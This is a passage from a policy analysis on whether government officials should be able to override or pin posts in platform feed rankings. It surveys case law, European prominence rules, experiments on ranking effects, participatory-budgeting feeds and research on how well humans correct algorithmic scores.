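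Davila has since refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which in September 2025 upheld SB 976 against an earlier challenge. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting another of California's child safety laws, notes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that *Moody* also makes it harder to get a whole law struck down in advance. The companies may therefore lose even if ranking is sometimes speech.

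A win for California would not establish that a state may override a platform's ranking. SB 976 limits a type of feed for minors without favouring anyone's message, whereas a duty to put official posts first would favour the government's. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A platform would rely on that ruling if a state ordered it to put a county's notice at the top of its feed. The comparison with a newspaper is weaker if a feed only reflects its users' preferences, but the state would still have to defend favouring its own message.

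Officials can also ask platforms to make changes instead of legislating. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that those officials were likely to cause them future harm that an injunction would prevent, so it did not decide whether the contacts were lawful. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

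A county that emails X to ask for its flood warning to appear higher is persuading the company, but a minister who adds that the company's immunity depends on the answer may be coercing it. After *Murthy*, a resident whose post dropped would struggle to get a court to consider whether the government had used persuasion or coercion. She would have to link her low view count to a conversation between officials and the platform that she never heard, when her post could have scored badly anyway.

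### Prominence rules in Europe

European countries are more willing to regulate what people see first. Broadcasting rules have long given some channels, typically public ones, a good position in television programme guides. Since 2018 the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has expressly allowed member states to require "appropriate prominence" for audiovisual services of general interest.

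A channel's position in these guides seems to affect its audience. *Prioritisation Uncovered* (Mazzoli and Tambini, 2020), a study for the Council of Europe, cites British viewing data in which channels lower on the list generally reach fewer people. Popular channels may get better slots, which would explain part of the pattern, but the study also cites experiments in which moving a channel changed its audience.

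Mazzoli and Tambini also see dangers. Governments or companies could capture decisions about what counts as public-interest content, and prominence could become "soft propaganda" for some sources and soft censorship of others. Their proposed safeguards include minimum legal and technical standards for curation, developed jointly by regulators and industry, and ownership and independence rules that limit both state and market power over what people find. They also want any duty or incentive to leave users free to choose something else. (The study represents its authors' views and not necessarily the Council's.)

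Rules that promote public broadcasters show that a democracy can regulate prominence, but they are weaker support for letting officials pin posts. A public broadcaster should be independent of the government whose rules promote it, so its editors can use their prominent position to report, for example, that the flood defences failed. A county press office works for the county and lacks that independence.

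The pandemic is a closer precedent. In 2020 nearly all the major platforms gave prominence to health departments, the World Health Organization and public broadcasters. Mazzoli and Tambini describe how the companies made the change themselves, partly to honour a European code on disinformation, and limited it to COVID-19. They also cite research finding that state-backed news about the virus reached much larger audiences than independent news. This doesn't show that the promotion caused the difference. Still, a platform that favours "official" sources has to decide which governments' outlets qualify.

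### Ways around the feed

Opponents of government control say that an authority has other ways to reach people. These vary a good deal in usefulness.

An authority fully controls the order of notices on its own website, but residents have to visit it. Many will look for it through a search engine, where another company's ranking determines whether they see the county's page or a rumour. The website works best when every other channel directs people to it for details.

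For evacuations, direct phone alerts work much better than government control over ranking. With cell broadcast, mobile masts send a short message to every compatible phone in an area, so no one needs a list of numbers or a prediction about who will react. European telecoms law requires mobile operators to carry such alerts where a country has a public warning system. If a flood warning goes out this way, its ranking in a feed matters far less. But an authority has to save these alerts for serious danger, so they do little for its ordinary notices.

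A chronological feed, in which later posts soon push the warning down, may also have unintended effects. Withrow and Weissmann cite an experiment in which users who moved from an algorithmic to a chronological feed became more likely to click on partisan news sources. This isn't direct evidence about flood warnings, but it is a good reason not to treat chronological order as neutral.

User-chosen ranking fits this view best, because readers keep control. A platform could let residents tick "show my county's emergency notices first" or, as the social network Bluesky does, let them subscribe to a ranking that someone else has designed. The county's notices would appear first for residents who chose that, and they could change their minds at any time. But if 8% of 200,000 residents tick the box, 184,000 still depend on the ordinary ranking, probably including most newcomers who don't know that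 the river floods.

An authority can also leave the platform. Germany's defence ministry stopped posting routinely on X in January 2025, saying that factual debate there had become increasingly difficult. It moved to a WhatsApp channel but kept the option of replying on X in exceptional cases, such as disinformation campaigns. The ministry still relies on a commercial platform, since Meta owns WhatsApp. Losing casual readers is also less of a problem for a ministry that mainly explains policy than for an agency that warns of floods.

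For other authorities considering this, the number of people who see a typical message is a better measure than the number who follow or join. Suppose, with invented figures, that a county has 40,000 followers on X and 6,000 people join its new channel. If 3% of followers saw a typical post and 60% of members open a typical message, its readers rise from 1,200 to 3,600, even though the channel has 85% fewer members than the X account had followers. This comparison leaves out some residents who never followed the county but would have seen its warning on X because a neighbour reposted it, and the county could easily lose these readers, who are hard to count.

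The alternatives therefore cover life-threatening emergencies quite well but ordinary notices badly. Most also do not help a resident whose own post ranks low.

### Would a narrow emergency control be different?

Supporters of an override can reply that they want a control only for emergencies, not general power over the feed. It could move a notice up the ranking but not push down a chosen critic's posts, would expire automatically, and would leave a public record.

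| | Emergency control | General power |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A listed hazard, such as a flood, fire or chemical leak | Anything officials consider important |
| Content | What has happened, where, and what to do | Any message, including praise for the government's response |
| Effect | Raises one notice for people in the affected area | Raises or lowers any post for anyone |
| Duration | Six hours unless someone renews it | Until officials change their minds |
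| Record | A public log of the text, area, times and person responsible | Private requests, if anyone keeps a record |

Opponents have good reason to hesitate, because governments usually decide what counts as an emergency. India's October advisories dealt with sensitive periods and content that might affect public order. A government facing large protests could describe them in the same terms and pin a police statement above videos of the police. Limiting emergencies to a closed list of physical hazards gives some protection, especially if officials can't extend the list without a public vote.

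The Indian dispute also weakens the case for refusing any formal control. India's government had no pin button but could still apply pressure through the threat to Meta's immunity, private meetings and advisories to a single company. It would keep all of these even if no agency anywhere could pin a flood warning. Refusing the press officer a control therefore leaves political influence over the feed with governments important enough to summon Meta's executives, which excludes counties.

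Opponents might answer that a formal control makes the next government demand harder to refuse, since a company that has built a way to pin flood warnings can no longer claim that it is unable to pin police statements. But platforms probably can't make that claim credibly now, because they showed during the pandemic that they can promote official sources when they want to.

The American objection about compelled speech would mostly disappear if X offered the control voluntarily, on the same terms to every verified emergency agency. It would return if officials threatened X for turning down a request. The log should therefore include refusals, and any message from an official about them, so that residents can see whether the company was free to refuse.

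## How much ranking changes what reaches the public

An override or a right of challenge is worth having only if ranking makes a substantial difference to what people see. To measure that difference, researchers need to compare what people see under two different orderings. They have done this on X, where ranking changed the contents of feeds a great deal but barely changed the share of posts from official accounts. Studies of floods and cyclones describe the difficulties agencies face but can't isolate the effect of ranking. On one widely used participation platform, cities mostly show proposals in random order, so ranking probably explains fewer lost proposals there than critics suggest. The effect is most certain in a reading queue, where a low place can mean that nobody opens the message.

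### Official warnings in the New South Wales floods

In May 2025, floods on the Mid North Coast of New South Wales, Australia, killed five people. Authorities issued more than 530 flood warnings for the region that month. *Community experiences of the Mid North Coast Floods* (Marx, 2026) covers 858 warning posts from 18 accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X between 16 and 25 May, along with 29,679 public comments on them. One researcher read the comments and sorted them into seven themes, such as trust in the authorities and decisions about evacuation, and discussed unclear cases with a colleague.

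Of these comments, 54% were on posts by NSW Incident Alerts, a Facebook page that collects and repackages official warnings but doesn't belong to any agency. Marx thinks feeds favour such pages because the pages keep people talking on the platform, whereas agencies send people away to their own apps and maps.

But comment counts don't measure reach, because people can read a warning and act on it without commenting. NSW Incident Alerts may also attract more discussion because it combines several agencies' warnings, or because many residents already followed it. Official posts could also draw many comments. Fire and Rescue NSW, a government agency, wrote the post with the second-most comments, about 1,700.

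Even if the ranking does favour NSW Incident Alerts, residents still get the official warnings it passes on. Marx worries more that pages that combine warnings can lose the local detail, and that page owners who earn money from attention have a reason to dramatise.

Many of the comments describe problems that pinning the warnings to the top of the feed would not have solved. One resident asked whether a disaster declaration covered the town of Taree, and an official had to explain that Taree was part of the "MidCoast LGA", a local government area. Others complained that warnings arrived after the water had risen, or that agencies directed residents without power or reception to apps.

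Pirasteh, Bahl and Marx (2025), in *Algorithmic Audiencing in Natural Disaster Response*, studied social media discussions of Cyclone Alfred, which hit the region a few weeks before the floods. They found that agencies' posts were informative but reached few people, while short visual posts, such as Instagram reels by local creators, reached many people but contained little information. Administrators of Facebook groups, such as those for migrant communities, passed official information on to members in groups where the feed's ranking had little effect.

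This study compares reach, but an agency's notice and a creator's reel differ in format, author and existing audience as well as in how the feed treats them. A popular local creator's reel might reach more people than a road-closure notice even if every feed were chronological. The finding about group administrators is more useful to a county, which can get to know them before the next flood without the platform operator's help.

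### Do feeds punish links?

Marx also advises agencies to link away from the platform less often, because he believes that feeds show posts with such links to fewer people. The county keeps its flood map on its own website, where it can correct errors and control the wording. If Marx is right, linking to the map would mean that fewer people see the press officer's warning.

However, he takes this penalty from earlier research on how platforms earn money from attention, and does not compare the reach of official posts with and without links. His evidence shows that agencies often sent people elsewhere and that an unofficial page attracted more discussion, but he infers that the algorithm connects the two.

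A larger study comes closer to testing it. Sutton, Renshaw and Butts (2020), in *COVID-19*, analysed 149,335 tweets by 690 accounts of American health agencies, emergency managers and elected officials, plus a few international bodies, from February to April 2020. After accounting for topic, number of followers, type of account and time of posting, they found that users retweeted posts with a link about 30% less often than posts without one. Posts with a video got about 63% more retweets.

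Retweets depend on how many people see a post and how many of them share it. Twitter's ranking may have shown posts with links to fewer users, or readers may have followed the link and forgotten to retweet. These data can't distinguish the two explanations. Most official posts spread little in any case, and half had three retweets or fewer.

View counts measure reach more directly. After X began displaying them in December 2022, *Chicago Public Health Department Social Media Communications on Twitter* (Boyce, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) recorded them for 376 of the department's posts. The median post had 1,146 views, in a city of about 2.7 million people. Posts with images had 2.59 times as many views as posts without any media, and Spanish-only posts had a third fewer views than English posts.

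The measured reach is low, but ranking may not be the cause. A department with few followers would get few views however posts were ranked. Staff may also have added images to the notices they expected people to care about most, so adding an image to a dull notice might not more than double its audience. Boyce and colleagues did not test the effect of links. An agency could test this by publishing similar routine notices, choosing at random which ones carry a link, and comparing the view counts. The result would matter for policy because an agency that can restore its reach by putting road names in the post, instead of behind a link, has less need of an override.

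### What emergency staff report

In a survey of emergency professionals by Purohit and colleagues, over 90% of respondents said that social media could have somewhat high or very high value for coordinating and sharing timely information. Asked to name the most critical barrier to using it in an emergency operations centre, 36% chose a lack of staff or management support and 29% chose unverified information. The survey does not list ranking as a barrier, but the question was about using social media inside the centre, not about whether residents saw agencies' posts.

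The 11 interviewees were more concerned that the public has scattered across platforms. One county official asked how an agency could reach people whose political views determine which platform they use. An override on X can't help an agency reach residents who are on TikTok or Nextdoor.

Another county official described a problem close to the lack of an override. Someone had replied to one of her agency's posts with a graphic video about radiation, which stayed there for weeks as the only comment. Neither the agency's policies nor Twitter let staff delete it, so they kept publishing good posts to push it further down. Pinning a post would not have removed the video either. Publishing more posts takes staff time, which is what agencies lack most. It also works only if new posts displace old ones, so it may fail on a feed that ranks by predicted reactions. This is only one person's account,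 but it shows that officials want to correct what appears around their posts as well as where the posts rank.

### Experiments that changed the feed

The disaster studies examine a single ranking system, so they can't show what residents would have seen without it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to either the ranked feed or the chronological one, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Because the assignment was random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the feed and not from the kind of person who prefers it.

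The researchers also asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting. This captured two feeds for each person at about the same time, so differences in people's interests could not explain differences in content between the two feeds.

| Type of account | Share of posts in the chronological feed | Share of posts in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
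| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Ranking cut the news outlets' share by more than half. This could hurt public authorities indirectly, since the emergency staff Purohit and colleagues interviewed still rely heavily on broadcasters and press releases. If a local newspaper repeats the county's flood warning, a resident with a ranked feed is less likely to see the newspaper's post.

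Official accounts' share rose slightly, though the rise may be due to chance (P = 0.055). This suggests that ranking on X in 2023 did not bury official posts on average, and it is better evidence on that question than the flood study.

However, the average could hide changes in which official accounts people saw. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the ranking may have dropped small agencies' notices and added posts from much larger official accounts. The shares also ignore timing and position. A warning counts the same in second place after five minutes as in 95th place after six hours, though only the first would reach someone in time to move a car.

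Gauthier and colleagues also measured whether the change in content affected people. Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed gave 4.7 percentage points more priority to issues Republicans consider important. They also became more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching the ranking off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranking, although the two groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. They detected no change in the share of official accounts people followed.

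Academics ran an experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election in which some Facebook and Instagram users were given a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, this substantially changed the political content those users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. A large change to a feed therefore doesn't always have a measurable effect on its readers, at least over a few months.

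Both experiments replaced the whole ranking, as a fallback ordering would, whereas a pin moves a single post. The closest parallel to a pin is another independent experiment that Gauthier and colleagues describe. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down in X's ranked feed, and this affected how users felt about the opposing party. Moving selected posts can thus affect users even when the ranking rule stays the same, which supports both the case for an override and the fear that a government might misuse one.

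None of these experiments measured whether people saw a flood warning in time. It would be unethical to hide a real warning from half a town to find out, but an operator could run the test with a less urgent notice, such as a reminder that a consultation closes tomorrow. The operator could pin the notice for a random half of residents and compare how many in each half saw it and how many responded.

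### The order of proposals on Consul

Anyone can look up the sort orders that a city offers on its participation platform. Hausladen (2026), in *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting*, checked them on sites that use Consul, an open-source program that more than 200 public institutions have adopted. Every site in her table opens in random order, and residents see another order only if they choose it, although she describes the sites' lists as typically ordered by popularity, recency or comments.

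| Sites | Alternatives to the random default |
|---|---|
| Cancún, Glasgow, Inverclyde, Renfrewshire, North Lanarkshire, Fryslân, Aarhus | None |
| Valencia | Newest |
| Marchamalo, Valladolid, Getafe, São Paulo | Most votes |
| Munich (2025), Garching, Jena | Newest, most comments |
| Gelsenkirchen | Newest, most votes |
| Munich (2026), Unterschleißheim | Newest, most comments, most votes |

To show that Consul buries unpopular proposals, a critic needs evidence that many residents switch to a sort order that buries them. Hausladen collected data on proposals and comments, but we can't tell from these how many people changed the sort order.

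### What ranking can explain in Munich

Munich's participatory budget had €1 million to spend in 2025. Residents submitted 1,043 proposals. The city's admissibility check removed 584 of them, and the other 459 appeared on the site for residents to like. The 20 most-liked proposals went on to the final vote, which eliminated the other 439. The site's sort order could not have affected the 584 proposals that never appeared there, so the officials' check is the place to start for anyone contesting why proposals fail in Munich.

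The random default also limits how much of the second cut ranking can explain. Suppose each of the 7,134 participants looks at ten proposals in a freshly shuffled list. The average proposal then gets about 155 views, and chance alone would keep roughly 95% of proposals between 131 and 180. If one viewer in ten likes a certain proposal, its luck with the order makes the difference between about 13 likes and 18. An author who persuades 40 neighbours to follow a link and like her proposal gains far more than that. (The ten views and the 10% are assumptions, not figures from Munich.)

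The most-commented order would be much easier to exploit. In 2025, 69% of proposals had no comments, so a few comments could lift a proposal above most of the list. In 2026, one account wrote about 40% of all comments, mainly on its own proposals and those of one other account. Hausladen also found that the share of comments written by a proposal's own author rose from 13% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

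Anyone who sorted by comments in 2026 would have seen that account's favourites near the top. The commenter may have intended this or may simply have been enthusiastic. Residents who kept the default random order would not have been affected, and the data don't show whether the comments produced any likes. If Munich is worried, it can remove the option to sort by comments. That would achieve more than an individual challenge, because a resident would struggle to prove that she lost a place because of someone else's comments.

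### What a low position costs

A city that uses one fixed order for a whole month has a more serious problem. Hausladen uses a simple formula for how much less support a proposal gets as it moves down a list:

$$\text{position weight} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.15 \times \text{rank}}$$

The weight is 0.87 in first place, 0.40 in tenth and 0.12 in 50th. Her simulation multiplies it by the chance that a resident would support the proposal on its merits. A proposal with a 50% chance on its merits would therefore get support from about 43% of the people who scroll past it in first place, 20% in tenth and 6% in 50th. Most people would stop scrolling well before 50th place.

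The effect of a proposal's position largely cancels out when the order is random and changes with each visit, because every proposal spends about the same time in good and bad positions, but it accumulates when the order is fixed. If a fixed order decides which 20 proposals go forward, a resident whose proposal starts in 50th place has good reason to want a different rule or someone who can change the result.

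However, the formula is an assumption, not an estimate based on people reading proposals in Munich. Hausladen chose a rate of decline between the rates that earlier research had found for web search results and for candidates' positions on ballots. Residents choosing how to spend public money might read further down a list than people looking for a website, or they might stop sooner.

### FairFeed, a simulated alternative

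Hausladen proposes a ranking system called FairFeed that shows residents proposals on topics they care about and gives extra exposure to proposals that few people have seen. It ignores likes and comments. Each proposal's score for a given resident is:

$$\text{score} = m + 0.5u - 1.5\,\frac{R}{R_{\max} + 1}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the proposal matches the resident's interests and 0.3 if it doesn't. The value of $u$ is 1 if the proposal has had less than half the average number of views, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the number of residents who have rejected the proposal, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest such number for any proposal. Residents can reject a proposal only after supporting two others.

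For a resident interested in transport, a little-seen bus shelter scores 1.5, a widely seen cycle lane 1.0, a little-seen playground 0.8 and a widely seen playground 0.3. Without rejections, the boost for little-seen proposals can't lift a playground above a transport proposal. This helps explain why Hausladen finds that giving neglected proposals extra exposure barely reduces relevance for residents.

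Rejections can have a large effect early on. If one resident rejects the cycle lane before anyone has rejected anything else, the penalty is 1.5 × 1/2, or 0.75. The cycle lane's score falls to 0.25, below even that of the widely seen playground. The same rejection would lower the score by only about 0.05 once another proposal had 30 rejections. A city that adopted the formula would probably want to ignore rejections until enough people had made them.

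To test the design, Hausladen simulated 7,134 residents and 459 proposals. Each simulated resident arrives to support one proposal and then browses others. The table compares how evenly each order spreads attention and how often residents support a proposal other than the one they came to support.

| Simulated result | FairFeed | Random | Newest or most comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with at least about 49 views | 100% | 98% | 7–8% |
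| Further proposals supported per resident | 1.4 | About 0.7 | About 0.7 |
| Residents who support at least one further proposal | 67% | About 44% | About 44% |

The first row is the study's strongest sign that ranking can matter on a participation platform. If everyone sorted proposals by newest or most commented, more than nine in ten would get very little attention. But random order avoids nearly all of this neglect, and Munich used it by default.

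FairFeed's advantage in support comes from matching proposals to residents' interests, which the simulation makes easy. It assumes that a resident who arrives for a cycle lane proposal cares about transport, and that any proposal on another topic is worth only 0.3 times as much to her. FairFeed ranks with the same topics and the same 0.3, so its estimates of the simulated residents' interests are exactly right. A real resident might arrive for the cycle lane proposal because a friend sent her the link, but care more about a ramp for her father.

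The results depend on other assumptions too. Only 14 proposals have quality scores based on what happened in Munich, and the computer drew scores for the other 445 at random. The main simulation assumes that authors with large networks don't write better proposals than authors with small ones. If they did, boosting little-seen proposals could promote weaker ones, but when Hausladen varied this assumption, the quality of the top 20 did not fall. She also assumes that the order changes which proposals people discover but not what they want. This may be false if reading about a neighbour's difficulties changes someone's priorities.

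The rejections raise the average quality of the simulated top 20 from 0.41 to 0.48 when residents use them sparingly. But some of that improvement comes from how the simulation was set up, with people rejecting low-quality and divisive proposals more often. Hausladen acknowledges that real residents might use rejections to suppress proposals that deserve a debate. Rejections also make cheating easier. An attacker needs 25 verified identities to get a weak proposal into the top 20, down from 36 without rejections.

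Hausladen has not yet tested FairFeed on people. In her prototype, residents describe their interests in their own words and a language model turns the description into topics, but nobody knows how accurately the model would do this or whether residents would trust the result. For now, her simulation supports keeping a random default more than replacing it, because random order spreads attention almost as widely as FairFeed and requires no information about residents.

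## Whether officials with an override correct the right errors

An override improves a ranking only if officials move the right posts. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from courts, banks and hiring, where software offers a score or a recommendation and a person may overrule it. On average, decisions made this way are worse than those made by the person alone or the software alone, whichever is better. Overrides help more when the software is weak, and probably when the person knows something that the software leaves out.

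### Experiments with risk scores

Some American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how well people use such a score. The researchers recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or commit a crime if released. A randomly chosen group also saw a statistical model's estimate. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers could compare every estimate with what happened.

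They scored each estimate with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (\text{estimate} - \text{outcome})^2$$

| | People alone | People who saw the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Harmless defendants rated as likely to break the terms | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

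The score made participants more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Their estimates differed from it 59% of the time, and only 24% of participants were more accurate than the score over their 25 cases. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident ones did slightly worse.

These differences are small, and the model's estimates were not very accurate. About 30% of the released defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release. If the same was true of the cases in the experiment, someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the participants who saw the model's estimates. The experiment therefore shows that people added nothing useful to mediocre estimates. It is weaker evidence about whether they would catch a glaring mistake.

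Participants also raised their estimates above the model's score more often for Black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%). Green and Chen attribute this gap mainly to criminal records, because participants raised their estimates when they saw earlier convictions that the model had already counted. A duty officer could make the same mistake with a reading queue by moving up every message containing the word "trapped" when the software has already given that word extra weight.

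The way a score is presented also matters. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several designs, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applications. They measured how far each design closed the accuracy gap between unaided people and the score.

| Design | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Show the score with the profile | 46% | 68% |
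| Ask for an estimate first, then show the score and allow a change | 60% | 82% |
| Show the score, then reveal the outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

Asking people to think first worked best, and it also shrank the racial gap in how much the score raised people's estimates by about four fifths. Revealing outcomes backfired because people saw that each defendant either had or hadn't broken the terms, and began to answer 0% or 100%. Explaining the score did not reliably improve accuracy. An override requires people to rely more on the score when it is more accurate, but they did not do this in nine of the ten combinations of design and task.

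### Professionals in hiring and lending

All these participants were laypeople, and experienced officials might do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions using recommendations from either software designed to be fair or a generic system that discriminated.

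Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the software was biased. They were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but they rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often, so their scrutiny did not remove the discrimination. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

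Replacing the software helped more. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though bias about nationality remained. This only partly supports governing the ranking rule instead of correcting its results, because the professionals' own preferences still affected decisions made with the fair system.

### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered a small difference. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update in which AI agents find, read and code the studies with little human involvement, estimates the difference at 0.35.

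Comparing people who see a score with the score alone is a demanding test. In Green and Chen's first experiment, seeing the score improved participants' estimates, but the result counts as a loss on this test because they still did worse than the score. An agency that can't let software act alone may care more about that improvement.

Within that average, Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI at the task and losses where the AI was better. Combinations of people and AI did well at creating things, such as text, and badly at making decisions. Decisions can improve with a better model even if human review starts to make them less accurate, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't quite follow. For example, if software improves from 80% right to 95%, and the same software with a reviewer improves from 85% to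 92%, the reviewer goes from adding five points to subtracting three, but the public still gets better decisions than before.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

The same reviewer can help one system and harm another. In an invented example, software sorts 1,000 messages into "read now" and "read later", and a reviewer reverses 40% of its errors but also 5% of its correct results.

| Software's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Correct results she reverses | Net effect |
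|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 85 more right |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5 fewer right |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 41 fewer right |

If $a$ is the software's accuracy, $f$ the share of errors she fixes and $r$ the share of correct results she reverses, the change per message is:

$$\text{net effect} = f(1-a) - ra$$

Her work does more harm than good once $a$ exceeds $f/(f+r)$, or about 89% here. Her skill is the same in all three rows, but as the software improves, there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct results that she might change by mistake.

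The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but during a flood they aren't. Moving a harmless message into "read now" wastes a minute of an officer's time, while someone could die if a plea for rescue is left in "read later". If each fix counted twice as much as each wrong reversal, the reviewer in the middle row would be well worth having.

An agency can check a reviewer's net effect without knowing the software's accuracy, by sampling the override log and counting how many of the changes were right. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer does more good than harm only when more than half of her changes are right. In the middle row, 40 of her 85 changes are right, which is just under half.

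None of this would be visible from the number of overrides alone, because a reviewer who made 85 changes and got them all right would have the same override rate. Green points out that some official guidance nonetheless treats frequent disagreement as evidence that human oversight is meaningful.

### What happened in real agencies

American judges often overrule risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its courts to use them. The tool recommended immediate release without cash bail for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only to 35% before falling back, according to Green and Chen. Green cites similar patterns elsewhere, and evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He counts these overrides as harmful.

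The racial gap is hard to defend, but a judge who rejects a recommendation is not necessarily wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a comparison in which a widely used pretrial tool's recommendations contained more errors than the decisions of judges working alone. The tool also wrongly predicted new offences more often, which suggests that following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail. But the review also reports that judges tend to release high-risk defendants who face a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants who face a serious one as dangerous.

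Other officials have deferred too readily. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, according to research that Green cites. In Poland, clerks could change the category that software gave to an unemployed person, but they rarely did. Deference, heavy workloads or mostly correct categories could explain the low rate.

The most encouraging case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions when the software showed them mistaken scores, and Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the errors. The staff also had the report itself, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the facts.

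All of these cases predate today's AI models. A more recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants could change a judgement after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did. They responded to how confident the advice was, but not to its source. Neither factor made a significant difference to the public. The cadets' training may explain this, but the study did not test the cause. Changing their answers less often would be an advantage only if the cadets kept correct answers more often than wrong ones.

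### Why people overrule the wrong results

Officials can make mistakes by trusting software too much or too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others made them rely on it less. Officials responding to a flood face both complex tasks and time pressure. Training may not prevent over-reliance. Green cites evidence that people keep deferring even after being trained and told to verify the results.

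People may also accept advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think, which the public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Similarly, a press officer who believes that complaints about the council are usually spam could leave a spam label on a critic's post but remove one from a school's.

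Workload limits how many errors anyone can find. In a study by Faas and colleagues, specialists checking AI-graded tests found it more satisfying to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades, than to check everything. Officials could also check rankings selectively. If the 20 most supported proposals go forward, they could check the ten on each side of the cut-off, where a wrong category or a mistaken merger is most likely to change the result.

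Fear of blame can make officials more cautious. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, but nobody can identify the harmless person she kept in jail. An official recommendation might change this calculation because she could say she had followed it. A Minneapolis Fed article on bail decisions in Kentucky describes research by Albright that separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Kentucky's courts already used algorithms when the state introduced recommendations, which gave Albright a natural experiment.

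A press officer's safest choice depends on how her superiors assign blame. If they blame her only for changes she makes to the ranking, she will leave it alone, even when she sees that a warning has dropped down the list. If they blame her for failing to pin a warning, she will pin every notice she can, including trivial ones.

An official's knowledge may matter more than any of these habits. Someone who sees only the facts the software used will often, at best, repeat its work less consistently. A county engineer who has just heard that a pump has failed has good reason to correct an urgency score, but has no such advantage in guessing which of two playground proposals residents would prefer.

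### From single cases to a ranked list

None of these experiments asked people to reorder a ranked list. The closest is a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five job candidates, first without AI suggestions and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. Their choices tended to follow the bias. The task resembles ranking because choosing one candidate leaves less room for the others. But participants could see all five candidates at once, whereas an official can see only a small part of a long queue.

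This makes errors at the bottom of a queue much harder to find than errors at the top. In the earlier example of a 2,000-message queue, the officer reads the first 150 messages and finds 34 of the 40 pleas for rescue. She will notice unimportant messages near the top, but she won't see the six pleas lower down. If she opened 100 of the remaining 1,850 messages at random, she would have just over a one in four chance of finding even one. Suppose 60 of the 1,850 messages were in Somali, including five of the six pleas. If she knew that the software handled Somali badly, she could read all 60 and find those five.

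Overrides in a ranking also need a different test from overrides in a yes-or-no system. Suppose she raises 20 messages from lower down and three turn out to be pleas. In a yes-or-no system, 17 of her 20 changes would count as mistakes, but in the queue their effect also depends on the 20 messages they push out of reach, those in places 131 to 150. If one of those was a plea, she now reads 36 pleas instead of 34, so her overrides have improved the result even though most were mistaken. If four were pleas, she reads only 33, and the result is worse. An agency can calculate this only if its log records which messages moved down as well as which moved up.

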